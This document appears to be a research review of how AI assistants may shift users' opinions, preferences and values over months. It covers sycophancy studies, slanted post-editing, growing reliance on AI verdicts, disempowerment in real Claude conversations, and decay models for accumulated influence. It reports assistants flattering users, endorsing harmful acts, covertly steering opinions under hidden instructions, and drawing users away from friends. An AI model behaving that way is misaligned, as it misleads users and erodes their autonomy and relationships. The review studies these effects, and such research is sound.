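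Light editing can change a conclusion too. Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. If the student had approved that edit, they would have been in much the same position as the people in the Swedish park. Nobody measured what the students thought afterwards.

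Models also tend to push different people's writing in the same direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve or draft social media posts while preserving their meaning. Gemma 3, one of Google's models, moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic tested except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. The opinions models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with the slant of their edits (0.41). On atheism, the stated opinions and the edits leaned in opposite directions, so an audit that only asks a model for its opinions could miss the slant of its edits.

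Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what such edits could do to a whole network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step,

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen in other people's posts.

λ measures how stubborn a person is. The AI moves every post part of the way towards a fixed point, so people see opinions that differ slightly from the ones their friends hold. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. A single edit then turns 0.5 into 0.53. If λ is 0.2 for everyone, opinion settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit. If λ is 0.5, it settles at about 0.53, and the network adds nothing. Weakly held opinions would therefore be the ones most open to this kind of drift. The example assumes that an AI edits every post, and the researchers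 tested the idea in simulations, not on people.

### Recommended and delegated purchases

Suggested text can change the preferences people express in writing, as well as the opinions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, some with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans and name more Western things, such as foods. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a user who intends to name the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan but accepts the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone". The experiment compared essays, so it can't show whether participants' tastes changed.

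Buying through an assistant raises the same question. If Joan's assistant recommends an electric car and she buys it, the sale shows only that the assistant influenced this choice. To find out whether it changed what she likes, researchers would have to randomise the recommendation and let her choose again weeks later without the assistant.

The older experiments suggest that it matters who makes the choice. If Joan picks the car from a shortlist, Sharot's results suggest that she will like it slightly more for having picked it. If she tells the assistant to buy whatever is best, her situation is closer to the condition in which a computer chose, which left people's ratings unchanged.

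Delegated choices could still change Joan's preferences if she comes to think of them as her own. In a 2014 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they saw the same pairs again, they were more likely than before to choose the face they had first rejected. An assistant that substitutes another brand when it reorders Joan's coffee might have a similar effect if she doesn't notice.

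Using a product can also change what people want, regardless of who chose it. Similarly, in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, talking to an AI made people more likely to want an AI next time.

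## Influence through agreement and personal advice

Experiments on persuasion usually measure how far people move towards the side the AI argues for, so they can miss the effects of an assistant that agrees with its user. Suppose Joan writes to her assistant about her brother, and it usually tells her that her frustration makes sense and that she has done more than her share. She already thought so in February, so her answer to a survey question about whose side she was on would not have changed by June. But she may have become more certain that she is right and less willing to ring him. She may also have started to prefer the assistant to the friend she used to talk to.

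### How readily assistants agree

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training on people's ratings probably encourages it, since people tend to rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In another test, which used statements about potentially harmful acts such as deceiving someone, 47% of the replies that clearly took a position endorsed the act.

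Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Science* that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The human answers came from professional columnists and strangers on Reddit, who had no friendship to protect. A user's friends might take the user's side too, so the gap between an assistant and a friend could be smaller than 49%.

### Becoming surer of being right

Cheng and colleagues then tested how this agreement affects people. In the first experiment, 804 people read about a dispute from the forum and imagined they were the writer. Some read an AI's answer saying they were not in the wrong, and others read a rewritten answer saying they were. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable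 and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the agreeing AI than with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated the answers as good | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Would use the AI again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

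The measure of repair combined people's intentions to apologise, to do something to make things better, and to change something about themselves, but nobody checked whether they later apologised. People also trusted the agreeing AI more, and described it as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical one that way. A friendlier writing style made no difference to how right people felt. The agreeing AI's answers mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the results. If nothing in a conversation prompts Joan to think about how her brother saw what happened in February, she has less reason to ring him.

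These experiments compared agreement with criticism, and neither included a neutral assistant. The 1.03-point difference therefore combines any rise in people's sense of being right caused by agreement with any fall caused by criticism. For example, agreement could have raised it by 0.3 points and criticism lowered it by 0.73. The experiments show that an assistant's stance considerably affects how right people feel, but they don't show how much agreement alone increases that feeling.

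Similar changes occur in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Sycophantic chatbots made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. They also inflated people's belief that they were better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Extremity and certainty both tend to make an attitude harder to change, so a few such conversations could make a person's opinion more resistant to the next argument without changing the opinion itself. If Joan has mixed feelings about the congestion charge, however, extra certainty may not protect her view, because certainty can make mixed attitudes less stable.

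### How selected evidence raises confidence

An assistant can make someone overconfident without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in which evidence people see. The mathematical model in the paper concerns a person who reasons correctly from each piece of evidence but doesn't realise that the AI picks examples to fit their hypothesis. The rule for updating on one example is

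odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the example if the hypothesis is true / chance of it if the hypothesis is false).

Suppose Joan suspects that her brother avoids helping with their father. If she is right, 80% of the relevant episodes should fit her suspicion, compared with 40% if she is wrong, because he is sometimes busy. Each episode that fits then doubles the odds that she is right (0.8 / 0.4), and each one that doesn't fit divides them by three (0.2 / 0.6).

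Suppose she is wrong, starts at even odds and considers ten episodes. In a fair sample, four fit her suspicion and six don't, so the odds become 2⁴ / 3⁶, and she ends up about 2% sure that he avoids helping. If the assistant steers her towards the mix of episodes her suspicion predicts, eight fit and two don't, so the odds become 2⁸ / 3², or about 28 to 1, and she ends up about 97% sure. All ten episodes really happened, but she mistakenly treated them as a fair sample. She would have avoided this mistake if she had known how the assistant chose them.

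In the accompanying experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Some saw examples drawn at random from the true rule, which often clashed with what they expected. Others talked to ordinary GPT, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points (0.24 SD) on average between the first and third rounds, but they got no closer to the rule. The changes in confidence varied widely, and if they followed a bell curve, about four in ten of these people became less confident. The puzzle also differs from a family quarrel in that it has a right answer and people have no stake in it.

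The effect could reinforce itself. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which a user proposes an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI affirms again. The model shows that even an ideally rational user can spiral into false confidence this way, but how often this happens to real users depends on how often they hear from anyone else.

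### How memory affects agreement

Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that researchers at MIT and Penn State University studied whether models become more sycophantic as they accumulate information about a user. Thirty-eight people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then compared how five models answered with and without this history.

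Conversation history made four of the five models more agreeable when they gave personal advice. The largest increase came when a model had a condensed profile of the user, a feature that many newer assistants include. Unrelated text from invented conversations also made some models more agreeable, so conversation length alone may contribute. Models took on the user's political outlook only when the conversations revealed it, and participants said the models understood their politics about half the time.

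The study measured changes in the models, not in the 38 people, so it suggests that Joan may get more agreement in June than she would have in January, but not that the agreement will affect her more. In other studies, personal information has had small effects on users. It added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and it didn't make people feel closer to the assistant in Google DeepMind's five-day trial.

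### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a neutral assistant, which the earlier experiments lacked. In their three-week trial, people with an assistant had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. They chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. To make the neutral version, they had a second model remove affirming language from GPT-4o's ordinary answers. They therefore compared the affirming assistant with one that was probably more impartial than the assistants most people use.

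People with the affirming assistant were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. Their certainty didn't grow over the three weeks. The trial found no effect on intellectual humility (0.01 SD) and no clear effect on whether people thought they were better than average (0.06 SD). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming AI didn't make people blame the other party more than a neutral one did, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective.

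These results suggest that much of the gap between agreement and criticism in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues came from the criticism. But in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people rated an affirming AI 0.39 SD higher than a neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. The trial also offered 16 different topics and wasn't designed to bring people back to the same dispute, so it is a poor test of cases like Joan's, where she raises the same quarrel every week. So far, there is good evidence that an agreeing assistant hardens views more than a critical one does, but only weak evidence that it hardens them more than a neutral one.

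The clearer changes involved other people. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people what they wanted from an adviser. Respondents valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (0.77 SD). Yet in a test with 391 people, emotional support was one of the things the affirming AI provided better than the neutral one (0.54 SD), though it was no better at giving useful information.

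In a third experiment, with 592 people, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand a problem after discussing it with the affirming AI (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were larger when the other person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. Someone who has just spent half an hour discussing a problem with the AI might reasonably decide not to call a friend about it.

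Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by both assistants, and more steeply so by the affirming one than the neutral one, though neither kept any memory of earlier conversations. People with the neutral assistant felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for people with the affirming assistant. The smaller gap may help explain why people with the affirming assistant were less satisfied with their social lives and more drawn to it for advice, relative to friends and family. This explanation is less certain than the effects because the researchers randomised which assistant people used, but not how understood they felt.

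Three weeks with the affirming assistant changed how people felt about their social lives, but the trial detected no change in how much time they spent with others.

Letting people choose their assistant's style may not reduce these effects. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

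### Asking the assistant to decide

The kind of help people request can also show a preference for the assistant. Joan could ask for several ways to read her brother's last text message, or she could ask what he meant by it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of request "oracle" use. It covers asking an AI to interpret a person, judge who is right, make a personal decision or write a personal message from scratch, but not asking for options, considerations or edits to one's own draft.

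*LLMs as Oracles* uses records from 1,015 people in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. Agreement can't be the whole reason for the difference, because the challenging assistant had the same effect. Perhaps people ask for verdicts more often when an assistant takes a side, whether for or against them. The trend over the three weeks was the same in all three groups, so there was no sign that affirmation gradually made people more dependent on the assistant's judgement.

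A separate part of the paper covers a much longer period. The researchers recruited 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude and used a program to label the 140,834 messages these users had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal questions with no single right answer, the odds that a given person's request was of the oracle kind rose by about 40% a year, so someone who started at 50% would be at about 58% a year later. Each person's total number of messages also roughly doubled every year.

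Requests to decide and to interpret became more common, while requests to write a personal message became rarer. As a result, oracle requests did not clearly rise as a share of everything people typed. The increase might reflect growing dependence, but models also improved greatly over those years, and asking a better model for a direct answer may be sensible. The 52 people were also an unusual group. Of 932 who began the first survey, only 139 used AI enough for personal matters to qualify, and most of those never completed the study.

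Only 12 of the 52 users correctly named their most frequent type of request, and users tended to underestimate how often they asked for a verdict. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said they intended to make fewer oracle requests, though the study didn't check whether they did. A researcher who relied on users' own accounts of what had changed would probably have missed much of this pattern.

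People also ask an AI for verdicts more readily than they ask a person. In an experiment, 520 people each discussed a decision with an AI that was labelled either as an AI or as another participant. Requests for a verdict ("oracle requests") made up 20.0% of messages when the partner was labelled as an AI and 11.1% when it was labelled as a person. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers had told the model to behave differently when it was posing as a person.

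### How use creates a preference for the assistant

The 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI measured preference for an AI more directly. Its 981 participants became more willing to choose an AI for personal issues. The researchers asked separately about choosing a human, and the share willing to do so fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Since participants could choose both, the fall shows that the AI was partly replacing human listeners.

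The fall depended on what the researchers had assigned people to talk about.

| Assigned topic | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 80.5% | 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% | −1.5 |

The rise in willingness to choose an AI followed the same pattern, so time spent with a chatbot is not enough to produce the shift. A month of asking her assistant about second-hand cars would probably not have made Joan want to discuss her brother with it.

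Shi and colleagues also used a model to classify what happened in the conversations. People whose assistant validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for starting preference and assigned topic. A one-standard-deviation increase in validation was associated with nearly double the odds of choosing an AI. People who shared more problems also became more likely to choose an AI. These associations don't establish a cause, because someone who is warming to the assistant will tell it more and so give it more feelings to validate.

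The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but more than half dropped out or failed to meet its requirements, which included a minimum amount of chatbot use. If people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot were more likely to leave the personal group, the results would overstate the shift. The researchers also recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they went to the next time they were upset. Fang and colleagues (2025) report other outcomes of the same trial, including the effects of using voice instead of text, so the two papers cover the same month and many of the same people.

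In the five-minute experiments reported alongside the trial, Shi and colleagues found that people who had asked for a human but got an AI afterward rated its emotional support as highly as people who had wanted an AI rated it beforehand. Those who asked for a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had expected. Part of the change in preferences may therefore be ordinary learning, in which people try something, find it better than they expected and want it again.

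Likewise, people who had asked for an AI but were given a person became more likely to choose a person next time, and people generally found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared. Experience with either partner seems to build a preference for it. In ordinary life that usually favours the assistant, because it is available at any hour and friends are not.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar effect of experience in Google DeepMind's five-day trial, where repeated use mattered more than personalisation. People came to feel closer to the model and grew more willing to take its advice. At first they were less willing when the model was instructed to personalise its answers (by 0.35 SD in the group with memory and 0.41 SD in the group with survey information). The memory group's model had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instructions themselves must have put people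 off, perhaps by making the model seem presumptuous.

By the end of the experiment, people whose model had no personal information were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that this group and the memory group became less comfortable asking humans, but the group whose model used the survey did not. They suggest that using survey answers made the model seem more like a machine, and so less of a substitute for a person. The experiment didn't test that explanation. It also can't show that using the AI caused the decline, since five days of questions about what is missing from one's relationships might make anyone warier of asking a friend.

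Memory did have one effect that could matter over a longer period. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, although both groups rated their conversations as equally intimate. An assistant that remembers may therefore learn more about its users than they realise, and the MIT results suggest it may then agree with them more. No trial has followed both changes in the same people.

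### What real conversations can show

In these trials, researchers paid people to talk and often chose the topics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had a model read and classify the conversations.

They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which can take three forms. A person's beliefs about reality may be inaccurate, their value judgements may not reflect their own values, or their actions may go against those values. Joan would fit the first if an assistant convinced her that her brother was stealing from their father when he wasn't. She would fit the second if she let the assistant decide whether loyalty required her to forgive him, and its answer didn't reflect what she cares about.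 She would fit the third if she sent him a cold message that the assistant had written and that she would never have written herself.

Researchers can rarely determine a person's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for each form. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two forms were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about healthcare, and fewer than 1% of those about software. The most common route to distorted beliefs was sycophantic validation of something the user already thought, while the AI rarely invented claims outright.

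The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that seemed to go against their values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements, the form closest to a change in values. This is weak evidence of how often such changes occur, since people would have to notice the change and then return to the same conversation to mention it.

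The rates are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate could distort the count. The 0.076% figure corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes.

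In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a distorted belief. Conversations with signs of regretted actions received a smaller share than average. Someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to complain about it, unlike someone whose message went badly.

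In the same set, conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Drift could explain the increase, but so could a change in who rated conversations or a greater willingness among those people to discuss their troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not link one person's conversations over time, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had changed.

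Even a full record of each person's conversations wouldn't have been enough, because a transcript can't show how someone would have developed without the assistant. A man who tells Claude that his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, and he might have found agreement on a web forum if Claude had challenged him. Someone whose values had shifted over many months might also show no sign of it in any single conversation, because they would sound like a person who holds those values.

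## Whether small shifts add up over months

Whether small shifts add up depends on how much of each shift people keep from one week to the next. Suppose Joan's assistant slightly favours the congestion charge, and each week of use moves its users' opinions by an average of 0.01 SD. If every shift lasted, six months of use would move opinions by 0.26 SD, slightly more than a typical persuasive message does. If each shift faded within days, the total would be little more than 0.01 SD.

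### A model of fading and renewal

In a simple model, people keep a fraction r of the previous week's shift, and the assistant adds a new dose, d:

this week's shift = r × last week's shift + d.

If each week adds a shift of d and people keep a fraction r of their existing shift from week to week, the total, starting from zero, is d after one week, d + rd after two and d + rd + r²d after three. As long as r is below 1, the total levels off at d / (1 − r), where the amount that fades each week equals the amount added. That limit is twice the weekly shift if people keep half each week, and ten times the weekly shift if they keep 90%. If they keep all of it, the total grows for as long as they use the assistant.

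A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before their basic income trial gives a rough value for r. In July 2026 they randomly divided 4,423 participants into two groups and paid them to discuss social media with the assistant. One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other group's was told to present both sides. The researchers removed the instructions after nine days but kept asking participants the same five questions about social media for another nine weeks.

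While the instructions were in place, the two groups' opinions differed by 0.168 SD. Three weeks later they differed by 0.101 SD, or 60% as much. Since 0.84³ is about 0.6, r, the fraction of a shift that remains after a week, is about 0.84. If each week added a shift of 0.01 SD, the total would level off at 0.01 / (1 − 0.84), or about 0.06 SD. It would get about three quarters of the way there in eight weeks, and the last three months of a six-month period would add almost nothing.

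The table compares the model with all seven surveys. The first two rows match because they supplied the value of r.

| Weeks after first survey | Measured difference (SD) | Model (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.037 |

The later readings are all close to the curve, but each has a standard error of about 0.04 SD, so many other curves would fit as well. The drop over the first three weeks is also uncertain enough to be compatible with values of r from about 0.5 to 1. Calculating r from the eight-week reading instead gives 0.88 and a ceiling of 0.08 SD, while the nine-week reading gives 0.81 and a ceiling of 0.05 SD. The researchers did not preregister the pilot, and only 52% to 66% of participants answered each survey. The model therefore only illustrates how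 shifts might accumulate. Still, the UK experiments with GPT-4o imply a similar r of about 0.8, since 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The effect faded differently on one of the five questions, which asked whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. The hidden instruction lowered agreement by 0.19 SD. The difference fell to 0.08 SD in three weeks, then stayed at around 0.1 SD for the next five weeks. People may forget part of what they hear quickly and keep the rest for much longer. If some of each dose never faded, the total would never level off. For example, if a tenth of each weekly dose of 0.01 SD were permanent, that part would add 0.026 SD in six months and 0.1 SD in two years.

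The model also helps interpret the basic income trial. If r is 0.84, a shift of 0.034 SD after eight weeks would come from weekly doses of about 0.007 SD, and the shift would level off near 0.05 SD. The trial's weekly estimates were flat, but their standard errors were nearly 0.02 SD, so a rise this slow would probably not have been detectable.

### Values that shifted for a few minutes

Shifts in opinions about social media may fade at a different rate from shifts in values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured value priorities three times in one session, using a questionnaire based on Schwartz's circle of values. In each phase, 200 US adults read a different dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it and completed part of the questionnaire. One dilemma, much like Joan's question about promotion, concerned someone who was offered a better-paid, more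 senior job in another city but whose partner preferred to stay.

In the second phase, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Nobody used AI in the first or third phase.

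The main measure, "personal focus", rises with openness to change and self-enhancement (which includes achievement and power) and falls with conservation (which includes security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others). Relative to the group that only read, personal focus rose on a six-point scale by 0.43 points (0.51 SD) with ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46 SD) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37 SD) with Gemini. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points. People's ratings of their own concern for others hardly fell.

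By the third phase, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. About a third of the gap closed because the reading group's personal focus rose, and the rest closed because the other groups' personal focus fell. The effect disappeared within a single session, which typically took 29 minutes. Conversation took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and the extra thinking time might have caused some of the original shift.

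If people keep almost none of a shift from one task to the next, daily conversations won't add up to a lasting change in values. But the shift could recur each time they ask for help with a decision. Joan might give ambition more weight than usual on the evening she discusses the promotion, and accept it. Her usual priorities could return by the next morning, but she would still have the new job.

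Other experiments have found more lasting effects on values and moral judgements. Rahman and colleagues cite one by Sharon Arieli and colleagues in which a 30-minute exercise meant to strengthen concern for others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot defended acts that participants had rated as wrong. Among the 47 people who returned, the average rating on a nine-point scale of immorality fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after and 6.81 two weeks later.

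This effect seems to have persisted without growing, although the paper describes it as growing stronger. Ratings of acts that the chatbot had not argued about also fell, by 0.03 points at first and 0.20 after two weeks, and subtracting those changes leaves a shift of 0.47 points both times. The chatbot defended only acts that people had rated above the midpoint, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people answer again, so some of the shift could have happened without the chatbot. The researchers report that this doesn't explain their result, but their check is imperfect because the acts used for comparison started with lower ratings.

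No single r fits all these findings. It would be close to zero for the value priorities, about 0.84 for opinions of social media, and close to 1 for the moral judgements and for the conspiracy beliefs that had not recovered after two months. After six months, a weekly dose of 0.01 SD would shift the value priorities by about 0.01 SD, opinions of social media by about 0.06 SD, and the moral judgements and those conspiracy beliefs by as much as 0.26 SD.

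### Trust, wear-out and habits

The model holds the weekly dose constant, but growing trust could increase it. During the four weeks before the basic income trial, participants' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Hidden argument later produced a shift of 0.060 SD in people who had trusted the assistant and 0.021 SD in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If trust doubled the weekly dose from 0.01 to 0.02 SD, the ceiling would also double, from about 0.06 to 0.12 SD.

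Each repetition could also add less than the one before. In an experiment by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky, people who read partisan editorials twice became more polarised than people who read them once, but the second reading added less than the first. Suppose an assistant is running out of new arguments, so that its weekly dose starts at 0.01 SD and shrinks by 10% each week. The total shift would peak at about 0.03 SD after seven or eight weeks and fall to about 0.01 SD by six months. An eight-week trial would then measure the effect near its peak.

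A shift can also change people's habits in ways that feed it. Someone who warms to the congestion charge might subscribe to a newsletter from its supporters, then hear more arguments for it every week. In the model, this means that each week's dose includes an extra amount, g, for every unit of the existing shift:

this week's shift = (r + g) × last week's shift + d.

If r is 0.84 and g is 0.1, a weekly dose of 0.01 SD levels off at 0.17 SD, compared with 0.06 SD if g is zero. If r and g add up to 1 or more, the shift keeps growing. The newsletter would also keep arriving if the person stopped using the assistant.

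### What happened in long media experiments

Studies of news and social media have run longer than most trials of assistants. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla with 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News. In September 2020, the researchers offered about 40% of the viewers $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN instead, and used weekly quizzes to check that they had. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks.

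Compared with the others, the Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN became more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They also rated Donald Trump and other Republicans less favourably. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and they did not like CNN any better. Two months after the payments stopped, most had gone back to Fox and their opinions had almost completely reverted.

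Fox presumably gave its viewers arguments for their old opinions, which would have reversed the shift faster than forgetting alone, so the reversal does not show how quickly people forget. Joan's shift could reverse the same way if everyone at work complained about the charge.

Changing people's social media feeds had less effect during the 2020 US election. Researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. Those users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

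In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest that turning the algorithm off does not undo its effect because it may already have changed whom people follow. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

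Turning the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not detectably change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Turning the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect.

The algorithm promoted conservative posts and also led some people to follow conservative accounts. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithm followed such accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People who follow an account see its posts in either feed, so part of the algorithm's influence can continue after someone turns it off. The simple model leaves out this kind of self-reinforcing habit.

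The experiment does not prove that habits caused the difference between turning the algorithm on and off, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence than people who had kept the default. The researchers did not turn the algorithm on for one group and then off again, which would have tested more directly whether the shift lasted.

The results suggest that taking an assistant away is not a reliable way to test whether it influenced a user's opinions. If the opinions stay the same, the assistant might have had no influence on them, or it might have changed what the user reads and whom they talk to, and those changes might sustain its influence after it is gone.

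### What a six-month study would need

The basic income trial, at eight weeks, appears to be the longest in which researchers have randomly varied what a general-purpose assistant tells people and tracked their opinions. Participants used the assistant for about twelve weeks, including the earlier familiarisation period. Most of the controlled trials that Mitchell and colleagues discuss lasted three or four weeks. They also list a twelve-week study of chatbot users by Skjuve and colleagues, but it measured intimacy and the sharing of personal information rather than opinions or values.

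*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) spanned two months but involved little contact with an AI. Its 576 participants either talked to one of five AIs about the environment or, in the control group, had no conversation. Some of the AIs appeared as talking characters, including a beluga whale. Two months later, after one more session in between, people assigned to the whale still chose products with less packaging more often than the control group did, by 0.66 out of four choices. None of the other four AIs had a clear effect by then. Only 287 people returned, and a technical fault left usable data from just 142 people in the middle session, so the researchers could not tell how much of the whale's effect came from the first conversation.

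A longer study would need many more people if the shifts are as small as the pilot suggests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ SD between two equal groups, a trial needs about 15.7 / δ² people in each. For a difference of 0.06 SD, that is about 4,400 per group. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would reduce this to about 1,600 per group if those opinions correlate at 0.8 with the final ones.

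That figure is correct only if everyone in one group uses an assistant and nobody in the other does. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second used one, the average difference would shrink from 0.06 to 0.024 SD, and the trial would need about 9,800 people per group. If half of them dropped out, it would have to start with nearly 20,000 per group. For comparison, Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423.

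Researchers could avoid the problem by giving every participant an assistant and randomising how it behaves. That would measure the effect of slanted or flattering answers, but not the total drift.

The study should also vary how long people use a slanted assistant. One group could use it for the last month, another for the last three months and another for all six, with a neutral assistant the rest of the time. Everyone would answer the final survey on the same date, after the same news. With a weekly dose of 0.01 SD, shifts that never faded would reach about 0.04, 0.13 and 0.26 SD. With r at 0.84, they would reach about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06 SD. Further surveys after everyone had returned to a neutral assistant would measure how much of the shift remained.

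Researchers should ask some of the questions on days when people have not used the assistant, so that they don't count temporary shifts in value priorities as drift. They should also assign some participants to answer only at the beginning and end, to check whether repeated questioning changes people's answers. Finally, they should record what people read, whom they ask for advice and which decisions they make, since these could sustain a shift after its original cause has gone.

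A company may replace the model behind its assistant several times in six months, so a change in users' opinions could come from a new model rather than from longer use. Researchers could avoid this by running their own platform and keeping the same model throughout. But by the sixth month, participants might prefer a newer assistant elsewhere, and the researchers would no longer control what most of the participants' conversations contained.

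## Which beliefs and preferences are most likely to move

No one has yet run a six-month trial, so a forecast for a user like Joan has to combine evidence from shorter experiments. Five factors matter most: how strongly she holds a view, how often the subject comes up, whether the assistant keeps pushing her in the same direction, how it influences her, and whether her life outside those conversations reverses the change.

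### Scoring the five factors

Each factor gets a score of 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is the most favourable to drift. A factor also gets a 1 if evidence is missing.

- **Strength.** A view scores 2 if the person has thought about it little or has few reasons for it. It scores 0 if they are certain of it, care about it and consider it a moral matter. Strength protects a view only against opposition, so a view that the assistant usually agrees with also scores 2.
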